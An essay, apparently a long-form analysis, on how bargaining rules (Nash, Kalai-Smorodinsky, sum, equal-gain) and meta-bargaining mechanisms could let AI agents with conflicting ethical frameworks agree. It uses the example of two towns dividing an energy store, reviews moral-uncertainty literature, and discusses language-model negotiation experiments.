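Nothing in either framework says how large its numbers should be. South's agent could double all its scores, so that its ideal scores 2 instead of 1, without changing which divisions or gambles it prefers. Two of the rules would then recommend something else:

| Rule | North's units, original scores | North's units, contribution scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
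| Nash | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Equal gain | 41.5 | 47.6 |
| Sum | 45.0 | 30.0 |

Doubling the contribution view's scores doubles every Nash product, so the same division still has the largest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses fractions, which don't change either. Under the sum rule, the contribution view now gains more from each unit returned to South than the need view loses, so the total keeps rising until the division reaches 30–60. The equal-gain rule moves the division in the opposite direction, because the contribution view now appears to gain twice as much from every deal and has to give up more before the two gains are equal. South's agent would therefore want large scores under the sum rule and small scores under the equal-gain rule.

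To use either of these rules, the towns must decide how many points on the need view equal one point on the contribution view. This is a moral judgement that neither framework supplies. A shared language could record the exchange rate, but the agents would first have to negotiate it, and with these numbers the side that got its preferred rate could gain 15 units.

The usual shortcut is to put both sets of scores on a standard scale. One way is to run each view's scores from 0 to 1, as the original figures do. Another is to give them the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Treutlein shows that this can leave one party worse off than it would be without a deal. In his example, two players each choose between two actions, and both score 0 if they pursue their own goals. Their scores are equally spread out, so standardising them doesn't favour either player. But the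 largest total comes from an outcome in which one player gains 3 points and the other loses 1, so the second player has no reason to agree.

Refusing to compare scores also has a drawback. Suppose people in North will die without more energy, while South's residents will only be annoyed at losing theirs. Multiplying the need view's scores by a thousand to express this would not change the division under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, because they depend on how much of its own range each view achieves, not on how important the whole dispute is. Many people would consider this a serious defect in a rule for dividing a hospital's power supply.

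A rule that ignores the scale of agents' scores can still reward an agent for misreporting them. The need score rises steeply and then levels off, so North's agent gains little from pressing for the last few units. If it claimed that every unit mattered equally, the Nash rule would give North 45 units instead of 42.7. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash rule agents do best to straighten their curves as much as they can, and that when they are dividing a single good they end up with equal shares. The towns' agents would likewise arrive at 45–45, whatever their frameworks really implied about intermediate divisions. A shared language might help by making each agent derive its curve from agreed facts, such as which services lose power at each level.

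### What happens if the talks fail

The disagreement point affects the result as much as the choice of rule does. Suppose a court would probably return part of South's deposit if the talks broke down, so that failure scores 0.4 on the contribution view. The Nash rule then gives North 38.2 units instead of 42.7. As with South's second battery, the result changes only because South's bargaining position has improved.

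| If the talks fail | Need view's score for failure | Contribution view's score for failure | North's units under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both views treat failure as no worse than the other side's ideal | 0 | 0 | 42.7 |
| A court returns part of South's deposit | 0 | 0.4 | 38.2 |
| The need view treats failure as much worse than 30–60 | −1 | 0 | 35.5 |
| The towns toss a coin between the two ideals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.8 |
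| Each town takes back what it put in | 0 | 1 | 30.0 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because a framework that gives weight to need should rate 30–60 far above a month in which nobody gets any power. But the worse a framework rates the failure to reach a deal, the less the Nash rule gives it, because it gains so much from any deal. The framework that gives the most weight to preventing cold homes is therefore at a disadvantage in the bargaining.

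In the last row, the agents have nothing to bargain about, because failure to agree already produces the contribution view's ideal division, in which North gets 30 units. If failure instead meant dividing the store by need, North would get 60. It is easy to defend letting owners keep their property until they agree to part with it, and just as easy to defend keeping essential services running while people argue. Whoever chooses between these defaults has largely decided the dispute between need and contribution before the agents make any offers. Even the coin toss, which seems more neutral, assumes that the two views deserve an equal chance, and someone who thought one of them plainly wrong would not accept that.

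The sum rule avoids the problem by ignoring failure. It recommends 45–45 in every row of the table. That split scores 0.5 on the contribution view, so South's agent would refuse it in the last row, where failure scores 1. The towns could limit the rule to deals that neither agent would refuse, but then the disagreement point would matter again.

Agents might also try to change what happens if the talks fail. Treutlein discusses "threat points", where each party chooses what it will do without a deal in order to strengthen its bargaining position. For example, South's agent could announce that it will disconnect a shared power line. Treutlein shows that using threats as the starting point can produce worse outcomes than if the parties had just pursued their own goals. The towns could rule this out by fixing the default in advance, but they would have to agree on it.

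### Bargaining between theories in one mind

Philosophers have also used this mathematics to work out what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is true. The best-known answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each action, the person multiplies each theory's score by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true) and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. This is a weighted version of the sum rule, so it too needs a common scale for the theories' scores.

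Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore what happens if the theories bargain instead. Their model treats each theory as a player with its own scores for the available actions, then applies the weighted Nash rule with the person's credences as weights. This rule doesn't require comparing scores across theories, and it gives the same result whether someone counts a theory once with a credence of 0.6 or as two identical theories with 0.3 each.

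The model works well when there is a good compromise. Suppose one action scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is the lowest available score on each theory, the rule picks the third action as long as the person's credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

With only two actions, one favoured by each theory, the same rule recommends choosing at random in proportion to the credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this odd in the case of a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. If each theory values every pound given to its own cause equally, the rule ranks splitting the money evenly and tossing a coin to decide where all of it goes as equally good. People who want to split their donations usually don't think a coin toss would be just as good. The towns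 would have the same problem if each view's scores followed a straight line, because a 45–45 division would then be no better than a coin toss between the two ideals.

The disagreement point is harder to choose here than in a real negotiation, because the theories aren't really bargaining and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider setting it at each theory's lowest score, at the top-ranked action of a theory picked at random, or at doing nothing.

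The first of these can go wrong if the list includes an absurd option. Suppose somebody adds 0–90 to the towns' list. The need view's formula scores it −3, and we can assume the contribution view scores it 0. If each view's worst score sets the disagreement point, the Nash rule then reduces North's allocation from 42.7 units to 30, although nobody would choose 0–90. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only options that no alternative beats on every theory, which would exclude 0–90.

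They regard the rule's dependence on how people group decisions as a more serious problem. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second is the common-sense one:

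| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under the Nash rule, Jenny should toss a coin for each decision if she considers them separately. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision that matters most under that theory. She could avoid this problem by considering every decision in her life at once, but that is impossible in practice, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to the same choices either way, provided the theories agree that the two issues are separate.

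This may help the towns more than it hurts them. If need matters most in January and South cares most about recovering its deposit in July, when it could sell the energy, the agents can trade one month for the other. But they would have to agree on which months to negotiate together, and each might prefer a different combination.

The bargaining approach is less prone to fanaticism, in which a theory that someone hardly believes determines what she should do because the stakes would be so high if it were true. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so a person who is almost sure that insects can't suffer might still calculate that she should devote her life to them. The Nash rule is less likely to recommend this, though it still can with some disagreement points.

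In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### A defence based on shares of a budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the approach with a different disagreement point. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of a person's money in proportion to that person's credence in the theory. If the representatives can't agree, each spends their share as they like. Someone with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another would split a donation 60–40, unless both representatives preferred something else.

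Sometimes they do prefer something else. Suppose Jane is equally divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. The first theory's representative would fund fertility treatment and the second's would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out, scoring 0 on both theories. Giving everything to malaria nets instead would score 3 on both, so the representatives agree to buy nets.

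This method is harder to apply when the options are all-or-nothing, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. Someone with 10% credence in the theory that favours pushing would have a 10% chance of doing it. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest taking whichever action is most likely to win the lottery, which here means not pushing.

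Kaczmarek and colleagues also reply to the problem of grouping by proposing that a person's options are the plans they are capable of deciding on now. Nobody can settle on a plan for an entire life, but almost anyone could consider Jenny's two decisions together, so she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. This makes the grouping less arbitrary, although they leave open exactly what "capable of deciding" means. The proposal also seems to imply that an AI agent able to compare much larger plans could get different advice than a person with the same beliefs would.

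To apply the budget method to the towns, we can give each view control of half the store. The need view would send its 45 units to North and the contribution view would send its 45 to South. No other division is better than this 45–45 split on both views. But the method assumes that we know who owns what. Nobody disputes that Jane owns her money, whereas South's agent could say that 60 of the 90 units already belong to South and that the need view has no right to control half the store.

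### How separate agents differ from theories in one mind

Setting the weights raises a similar difficulty. Within one person's mind, a theory has more influence the more believable the person finds it, but two towns have no equivalent. North's agent may be certain of the need view and South's equally certain of the contribution view, and South's ability to survive a month without the store is not evidence that its view is true. Weighting views by the number of agents who hold them wouldn't help much either, because a town could gain influence by splitting into several agents, as under the capped rule.

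A person also has no obvious motive to lie to themselves about how their theories score an action, and can carry out both halves of a bargain. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an early version of the budget approach, describes someone torn over eating meat. They might skip meat at dinner to satisfy the theory that objects to it, and in return do more charity work later to satisfy the other theory. Keeping that bargain takes only a good memory and some willpower, but separate agents need contracts, monitoring and penalties. If North's agent took more in January in return for accepting less in July, South's agent would need some assurance that North would keep the deal when July came.

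On the other hand, separate agents often know what will happen if they don't agree, whereas Jane has to stipulate it. They can also reject a compromise, so if both accept one, that is evidence that it is better than no agreement by each agent's own standards. The compromise may still be unfair if one of them had no good alternative.

### Which compromises people endorse

Most of these arguments appeal to what philosophers and economists find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied other people's judgments in *Intuitions of Compromise*. Participants, all adults in the United States, imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and then chose the "best compromise".

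In one case, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for each of the three. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Other cases involved waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart that showed the sum as an area, a chart that showed the product as a volume, or both.

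| What participants saw | Chose the largest product when the rules disagreed | Chose the largest sum when the rules disagreed | Chose the option both rules favoured when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People strongly preferred the Nash result, even when their chart was designed to display the sum. The last column indicates how well they understood the task. Random guessing would produce 33%, so the 42% for participants who saw only numbers suggests that many of them found the figures hard to follow. Moore and colleagues also found that, wherever the rules disagreed, people preferred the Nash result to maximising the lowest score and to versions of the sum that subtract points for inequality.

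These results are a reason to take the Nash rule seriously as a recommendation, but they don't test the hardest part of the towns' problem, which is comparing a point of need with a point of contribution. Within each case, all the groups measured their gains in the same units, such as dollars or days. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike the bargainers in the experiments on claims.

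The cases also used a single starting point, roughly zero, for measuring gains. Suppose rejecting all three proposals would also have cost each group $100 in existing savings. The gains would then be $201, $201 and $101 under the first proposal and $151 each under the second, and the Nash rule would switch to the first. Participants might have switched too, or they might dislike any proposal that does almost nothing for one group.

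Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4, the most capable language model they tested, and it also preferred the Nash result when the rules disagreed. But in the simpler cases, where both rules favoured the same option, it picked that option more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. Its apparent preference for Nash compromises may therefore have come from some other pattern in the numbers. Later models might behave differently.

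## When the parties also disagree about the bargaining rule

Each bargaining rule gives the towns a definite answer, but their agents still have to pick a rule. North gets 45 units under the sum rule, 42.7 under Nash's rule, and 41.5 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gain rules. If North's agent supports the sum rule and South's supports Kalai-Smorodinsky, they now disagree about rules instead of about need and contribution. A further rule for choosing between rules might not settle this, because they could disagree about that one too, and then about how to choose it. Voting wouldn't help either, because two voters who disagree tie, as they did over the weights of need and contribution.

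Economists call the study of this problem meta-bargaining. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits Eric van Damme as the first to model bargainers with different notions of fairness.

### Van Damme's mechanism

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) has each party name a bargaining rule instead of a division. For the towns, his procedure works like this:

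1. Each agent names a rule.
2. Each agent works out what its own rule would give its side, and demands that much.
3. The agents cross out every division that gives either side more than it demanded.
4. They apply the same two rules to the divisions that remain, and repeat the process until the demands fit together.

Suppose North's agent names Nash's rule and South's names Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the two views score the divisions as before.

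| Round | North's demand (Nash) | South's demand (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Units demanded beyond the 90 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7 | 48.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 47.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 47.5 | 0.1 |

South's demand keeps falling towards 47.3, so the towns end up with the Nash division. North's demand never moves because removing options that Nash's rule didn't select doesn't change its result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky result depends on the best score each side could still get. The first round lowers that score from 1 to 0.67 for the need view and to 0.62 for the contribution view. Because the contribution view's score falls further, the rule gives South a little less, which lowers South's best possible score again in the next round.

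With these scores, an agent that names Nash's rule gets at least what that rule would give it, whatever the other agent names. If both named Kalai-Smorodinsky, North would get 41.5 units, and its agent could raise this to 42.7 by switching to Nash. If both named Nash, neither could gain by switching, so both naming Nash is an equilibrium. Van Damme proved that Nash's rule is the only one for which both naming it is an equilibrium in every two-party bargaining problem.

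The proof covers only rules that meet four conditions. An allowed rule must choose a Pareto optimal division, treat the parties alike if their positions are identical, and choose the same division if a party changes the units of its scores. It must also be risk sensitive, which means that a party must not end up worse off when its opponent becomes more cautious about gambles. Van Damme also showed that the results of the allowed rules form an unbroken range, so an agent that wants a particular result in that range can find an allowed rule that produces it.

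Nash's original proof assumed that removing unchosen options does not change the outcome. Van Damme also showed that a much weaker axiom, which he calls recursivity, can replace this assumption. His result may appeal to people who dislike Nash's rule because it ignores removed options.

### Wasted energy and excluded rules

Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, points out that the mechanism does not always reach an efficient outcome, so some of what the parties are dividing can be wasted. If the towns swap the rules in the table, North's agent names Kalai-Smorodinsky and demands 41.5 units, while South's names Nash and demands 47.3. Both demands fit within the store, so each town gets what it asked for and 1.2 units go to nobody.

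Agents that cared only about their own scores would avoid this, since each could do better with the other rule. But an agent might name a rule because it thinks the rule is fair. For example, most of the people in the experiment on compromises preferred Nash results, and South's residents might tell their agent to name Nash's rule even though it gives them less. The mechanism would then waste energy because both sides were sincere. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified version of the mechanism that keeps van Damme's conclusions and has some other desirable properties.

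The list of allowed rules is a more serious limitation for the towns. It cannot include the sum rule or the equal-gain rule, because both give different answers when one party rescales its scores. A utilitarian and an egalitarian, perhaps the most likely pair to disagree about rules, would each have to give up their own rule before the procedure began.

Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes this restriction by letting the parties name any bargaining rule. His version also works for any number of parties and still supports Nash's rule. North's agent could therefore name the sum rule, and a third town could join. But being allowed to name a rule does little for someone who believes in it if the game is built to select another.

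### Whether the regress ends

The agents would still have to agree to use one of these mechanisms, and the choice of mechanism can determine which rule wins. Youngsub Chun proposed a variant of van Damme's mechanism in 1988. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only rule that passes van Damme's test of optimality under that variant. Chun's variant too can waste some of the gains, and the paper offers a corrected version under which Kalai-Smorodinsky still wins. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) describes another variant, under which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game.

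South's agent could look up these results before agreeing to anything. It would prefer Chun's mechanism to van Damme's, and the argument about rules would start again as an argument about mechanisms. So I don't think meta-bargaining ends the regress. It shows only that agents who have already accepted a procedure can start from different rules and still reach a single division.

Other procedures aim for a result between the rules. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes one that improves the disagreement point in stages until no gains remain. The towns could do this by guaranteeing each side the smaller of the amounts that the two rules would give it. With Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, North would be guaranteed 41.5 units and South 47.3, leaving 1.2 units in dispute. If the towns applied the rules again from there, both rules would give North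 about 42.1 units. The supporters of each rule could then stop, having conceded about half a unit.

The regress is less alarming here because the stakes shrink at each level. The original dispute was over 30 units, the choice among the four rules was worth 3.5, and the choice between van Damme's mechanism and Chun's is worth 1.2. At some point, the parties would lose more by arguing for another hour than they could gain.

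Some evidence suggests that this pattern is common. In *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, Steinerberger (2026) compares the rules' answers rather than their axioms, measuring how far apart the answers are. He finds that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Raiffa rules are strongly consistent with one another, although their axioms conflict. He also uses the measure to identify problem cases for the sum rule. These findings fit the towns example, where doubling the contribution view's scores left the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers unchanged but moved the sum rule's answer by 15 units. Agents that disagree only about whether to use Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky can probably toss a coin without risking much, but a committed utilitarian would risk more by doing so.

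A utilitarian and an egalitarian may be able to agree on a division if they are willing to negotiate the exchange rate between the two views' scores. Lloyd Shapley found in 1969 that, with suitable weights, the sum, equal-gain and Nash rules all recommend the same division. If the towns multiply the contribution view's scores by about 1.155, for example, the sum and equal-gain rules both recommend 42.7–47.3, the Nash division. Matveenko starts from Shapley's result in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation* and asks whether a repeated procedure for reconciling the sum and equal-gain rules could produce such weights. The agents would need a reason to accept the 1.155 rate besides the agreement it produces, and a utilitarian who thinks there is a true rate wouldn't have one.

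All these procedures also assume that the agents start with the right scores. An economist who doesn't know the scores can try to design a mechanism in which every equilibrium is acceptable, whatever the scores are. Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, argues that the narrowest target for such a mechanism that is efficient and treats the parties alike is a range of divisions. The range contains every efficient division that gives both parties at least half of what they could hope for. For the towns, North could get anything from 38.8 to 45 units, which includes the results of all four rules. Such a mechanism could rule out extreme divisions, but it could not decide between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

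### Learning agents with different principles

Experiments by Stastny and colleagues in 2021 show what can happen when agents have no mechanism and act only on their principles. In their concert game, a utilitarian agent insists on Bach, which gives one player 4 points and the other 1, while an egalitarian agent insists on Stravinsky, which gives each player 2.

Nash's rule recommends a third plan, so three respectable principles disagree even in a game with only two concerts. Under this plan, the players toss a fair coin and both follow it. They average 3 points and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives a product of 4.

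The difficulty comes from the lopsided scores. In a symmetric version, Bach gives the players 3 and 2 points and Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3. Every principle that treats the players alike can support a coin toss, so neither player has a principled reason to refuse one. In another of the paper's examples, one arrangement gives the players 15 and 10 points and the other 1 and 11. No impartial principle favours the second arrangement, so a player who insisted on it could hardly claim to be acting on a view of fairness.

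Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated games:

| Game | How it works | Can reasonable principles conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player can cooperate or exploit the other | No |
| Coin Game | Players earn 1 point for any coin, but lose 2 if the other takes a coin of their colour | No |
| Lopsided concert game | Players choose between Bach and Stravinsky, as above | Yes |
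| Lopsided coin game | Players can take one coin only together, which benefits one of them more, and another coin alone | Yes |

In the lopsided coin game, the players earn the largest total by always taking the shared coin. An agent that dislikes inequality will want the player who benefits less to sometimes take a coin alone.

The researchers used two learning methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Although the agents were given no principle to follow, different training runs of the concert game settled on different concerts. The second method is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner appears to have cheated.

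The researchers tested the agents with partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners they hadn't (cross-play). They rated each pair using whichever of the chosen welfare functions gave it the highest score, so an agent wasn't marked down for having an unpopular principle.

When strangers with different principles met in the lopsided games, the tit-for-tat agents failed for two reasons. In the concert game they didn't treat a mismatch as cheating, but they had no other way to respond, so they kept choosing different concerts. In the lopsided coin game they sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it. A shared language seems especially relevant to this second mistake. If an agent can say "I am limiting inequality" in terms its partner understands, the partner doesn't have to guess the reason from a series of moves.

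Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent begins with one function from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its set at random, and it punishes only what it still regards as cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. In one group of pairings in the lopsided coin game, an agent that accepted only the largest-total function scored 0.82 out of 1 with a partner like itself, 0.12 with a partner that accepted only the inequality-averse function, and 0.69 with a partner that accepted both.

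This result is encouraging, but it is early work with small learners, and the researchers wrote both the sets and the procedure for switching. They also discarded some runs, including ones in which agents trained to maximise the total in the concert game learned the egalitarian outcome instead. Discarding these runs makes the comparison between principles cleaner, but a less reliable guide to how often separately trained agents would clash. With LOLA in the lopsided coin game, nearly all the agents learned something close to equality. Those labelled utilitarian differed only slightly, and mixing the two groups caused little extra failure.

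Stastny and colleagues suggested that later agents might discuss the axioms behind the rules and choose among them together. Language models have since made such a discussion possible, and agents could conduct it using the value-based commitments that Edelman and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent that can explain its principle avoids much of the guesswork in the 2021 experiments, but its partner can still exploit its flexibility.

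### The cost of being flexible

An agent that accepts two bargaining rules will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. Suppose North's agent prefers the sum rule and South's prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky, and each can either accept both rules or insist on its own. If both agents accept both rules, they choose between them at random.

| | South's agent accepts both rules | South's agent insists on its own |
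|---|---|---|
| North's agent accepts both rules | 43.2–46.8 on average | 41.5–48.5 |
| North's agent insists on its own | 45–45 | 0–0 |

South gains 1.8 units by insisting if North is flexible, and loses everything if North insists too. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. It has one equilibrium in which North always gives in and another in which South does. In a third, neither agent can predict the other. If both care only about their own town's units, each then insists about 4% of the time, and the talks fail about once in 650 attempts.

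Failure is far more likely when the principles are further apart. If the agents instead choose between pure need (60–30) and pure contribution (30–60), they split the store 45–45 when both are flexible. In the unpredictable equilibrium, each then insists a third of the time, and the talks fail one time in nine. This is another reason to narrow the range of rules before the agents start insisting.

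Stastny and colleagues prove that good design can't remove the problem entirely. A principle is stable if, when both players follow it, neither can gain by deviating. If two players favour different stable principles and each sticks to its own, neither can do better than it would have done by joining the other's. In the concert game, this limits the first player to at most 2 points and the second to at most 1. The first can't get more than 2 by insisting on Bach against a partner who follows the Stravinsky arrangement, because then that arrangement wouldn't be stable.

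An agent designed to beat this limit against many kinds of partner must therefore give up stability, so somebody can gain by exploiting it. The proof applies even if the agents can talk to each other. Agents may also do much worse than the limit. If two agents each permanently punish any departure from their own principle, the first can end up always choosing Bach and the second always choosing Stravinsky, so that both get nothing while each treats the other as having broken a fair arrangement.

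A designer could add a principle for deciding when to change principles, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm. They note that agents may differ in these norms too. North's agent might alternate between the rules each month, while South's follows whichever rule the weaker party prefers. The agents would then need a further principle to settle that disagreement, and they could disagree about that one as well.

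### Whether agents can prove what they value

Exploitation seems to be a problem of lying. South's agent may say that it accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky when it would have accepted the sum rule rather than lose the deal. If North's agent could check whether that claim was true, it could refuse to give in to a bluff.

Some claims are fairly easy to check once the agents have defined their terms. If an agent says it follows an impartial principle, swapping the two towns' figures should swap the outcomes it recommends for them. South's agent could also run its rule on a hundred disputes between other towns, so that North's agent could check whether the rule gives the results South claimed. These tests catch a demand that no impartial principle supports, like the arrangement worth 1 and 11 points, but not an agent that has searched the impartial rules for the one that suits its owner.

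That kind of search is less rewarding when the agents commit to a rule for longer. Suppose the curves reverse in July, when South urgently wants its first units back and North has only ordinary uses for its own. Kalai-Smorodinsky gave South 1.2 units more than Nash's rule in January, but would give it 1.2 units less in July. If the agents must choose one rule for both months, South gains nothing by pretending to believe in Kalai-Smorodinsky. A formal language probably helps most here, because a January agreement to make "a reasonable compromise" would be too vague to enforce in July. The longer commitment works only if the agents can't predict which months will favour them, or if their gains and losses roughly cancel out.

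The parties may also know more about each other than an outsider does. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) gives a procedure for such cases. It applies a version of the egalitarian rule that improves the worst-off party's result first, then the next worst-off party's, and so on. The parties know one another's scores but the arbitrator doesn't, so the procedure uses their offers and counter-offers to reach the result the rule selects. If the parties are well informed and propose that result, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties. The neighbouring towns may know enough about each other's hospitals for this to work. Two agents that met online an hour ago would not, and Stastny and colleagues also warn that full knowledge of a partner's rewards may be unrealistic.

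Delay can reveal information that the agents won't volunteer. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) study trade between parties with private information and describe a rule under which the parties trade sooner when there is more to gain, and share the gains as they would under Nash's rule. An agent that expects to gain a lot has a reason to settle early, so its willingness to wait is evidence of how much it has at stake. But waiting is a poor test of sincerity when the parties' circumstances differ. North's agent would settle quickly because its hospital needs power tonight, and South's agent could wait for a week whether or not it believed what it had said about fairness.

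Verification can make exploitation worse. An agent can insist on one rule without lying, because its owner can build it to accept nothing else. The exploiting agent in the 2021 paper was like this, with only one principle in its set. If South's agent could publish its code and prove that it would reject everything except Kalai-Smorodinsky, North's agent would do best to give in. Without that proof, North's agent could hold out in case South's was bluffing. Inspecting the agents therefore protects North from false claims about values, but it also gives both owners a reason to choose narrow values.

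Another approach is to prevent a party from gaining by being narrow, whether or not its narrowness is sincere. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), one party proposes a set of outcomes, and if the other party rejects it, that party must propose a set at least as large. Suppose the towns apply this to the divisions between 60–30 and 30–60, and let whoever receives a set pick a division from it. North's agent might offer every division that gives North between 50 and 60 units, a range of 10 units. South's agent could reject this and offer the divisions that give North between 30 and 40, which is also a range of 10, and the most North could then get by picking from that set is 40.

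North does better to offer 45 to 60. South can take 45–45 from this range. Refusing wouldn't get South a better result, because its reply must be at least 15 units wide, and even a range from 30 to 45 would let North pick 45. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the mechanism leads to such compromises whenever both parties reason correctly about each later step.

The agents don't have to reveal how much they care about each unit, so they can't gain by exaggerating it. But the recommendation also doesn't depend on how much they actually care. It would be 45–45 whether North's last few units heated a ward or a swimming pool. The capped rule for dividing by need had the same weakness. The towns must also agree on which divisions to include and how to measure the size of a set. If they measured it by the number of homes that went from cold to warm instead of by units of energy,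 the midpoint would move, and each agent could work out in advance which measure it preferred.

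## Testing whether AI agents reach agreement

The mechanisms above assume agents that calculate their demands from fixed scores. Agents built on language models argue in words, and only experiments can show what they do when their principles conflict. The most useful experiment would pair agents with different ethical frameworks, give shared definitions to only some of the pairs, and count how many deals each group reaches. Several studies have done part of this.

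### A hospital triage experiment

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents divide a hospital's resources among eight patients. In the standard version, the hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots, limited nursing time and limited supplies of two medicines. The agents saw each patient's condition, needs and prospects, and details such as age, race and social position. In each of three rounds, each agent proposed a full allocation and gave its reasons.

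One agent gets its ethical framework from a book. Software searches the text for the five passages most relevant to the debate and adds them to the agent's instructions. The utilitarian agent gets passages from John Stuart Mill, the Rawlsian agent from Rawls, and the libertarian agent from Nozick. The other three frameworks are egalitarianism, care ethics and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The second agent has no assigned framework. In half the debates it has no special instructions, and in the other half it has instructions to favour patients who are white, young, male or rich. Fifty groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent make 600 debates.

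To judge the allocations, Chaki and colleagues give each patient a need score:

need score = number of needed resources the patient gets any of ÷ number of resources the patient needs

A patient with respiratory failure needs an intensive-care bed, a ventilator, medicine and nursing. If the patient gets only one dose of medicine and one hour of nursing, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Each of the six frameworks has its own measure, and most of these measures use these scores.

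| Framework | Measure | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Each patient's need score times their chance of survival, added up | Higher |
| Prioritarian | The same, with more weight for socially disadvantaged patients | Higher |
| Rawlsian | The lowest need score of any patient | Higher |
| Care ethics | The need scores added up, with more weight for vulnerable patients | Higher |
| Egalitarian | The Gini index of nursing hours | Lower |
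| Libertarian | The variance of the need scores | Lower |

If the books worked as intended, the agent that had read Mill should have done best on the utilitarian measure, and so on. Against the opponent without special instructions, this mostly didn't happen:

| Measure | Score of the agent given that framework | Best score of any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 5.541 (prioritarian) |
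| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.743 (prioritarian) |
| Egalitarian (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.131 (care ethics) |
| Care ethics | 0.934 | 0.946 (egalitarian) |

The Rawlsian agent ranked fourth out of five on its own measure. Chaki and colleagues suggest the models have a built-in prioritarian leaning, which they connect with evidence that language models lean politically left.

The way need is scored may also explain the result. Any amount above zero counts as a need met, so an agent can score well by giving every patient a little of everything. In the two towns, a split of 89–1 would count as meeting South's need as fully as 60–30 does. An agent that worries about disadvantaged patients tends to spread resources widely, so it may score well on the utilitarian measure without doing what a utilitarian doctor would want.

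The utilitarian agent may also not have been very utilitarian. In the one debate that the paper describes in full, the software searched Mill's book in the third round with terms from care ethics and Rawls, such as "relational care", "maximin" and "worst-off protection". The scores are also hard to interpret. A group's utilitarian score can't exceed the sum of its patients' survival chances, which would average about 4 if the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper's main description says they were. The reported averages go above 5, so the patients' chances presumably came from higher ranges.

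The libertarian measure is the least convincing of the six. Low variance means that patients have similar fractions of their needs met, and few libertarians would accept this as a test of justice. If the towns measured need properly and used this measure, 60–30 would get a perfect score, while returning the deposits, as an entitlement view requires, would score much worse. An appendix to the paper describes the same variance as an egalitarian measure, and the published results leave out the libertarian agent.

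### What the debates settled

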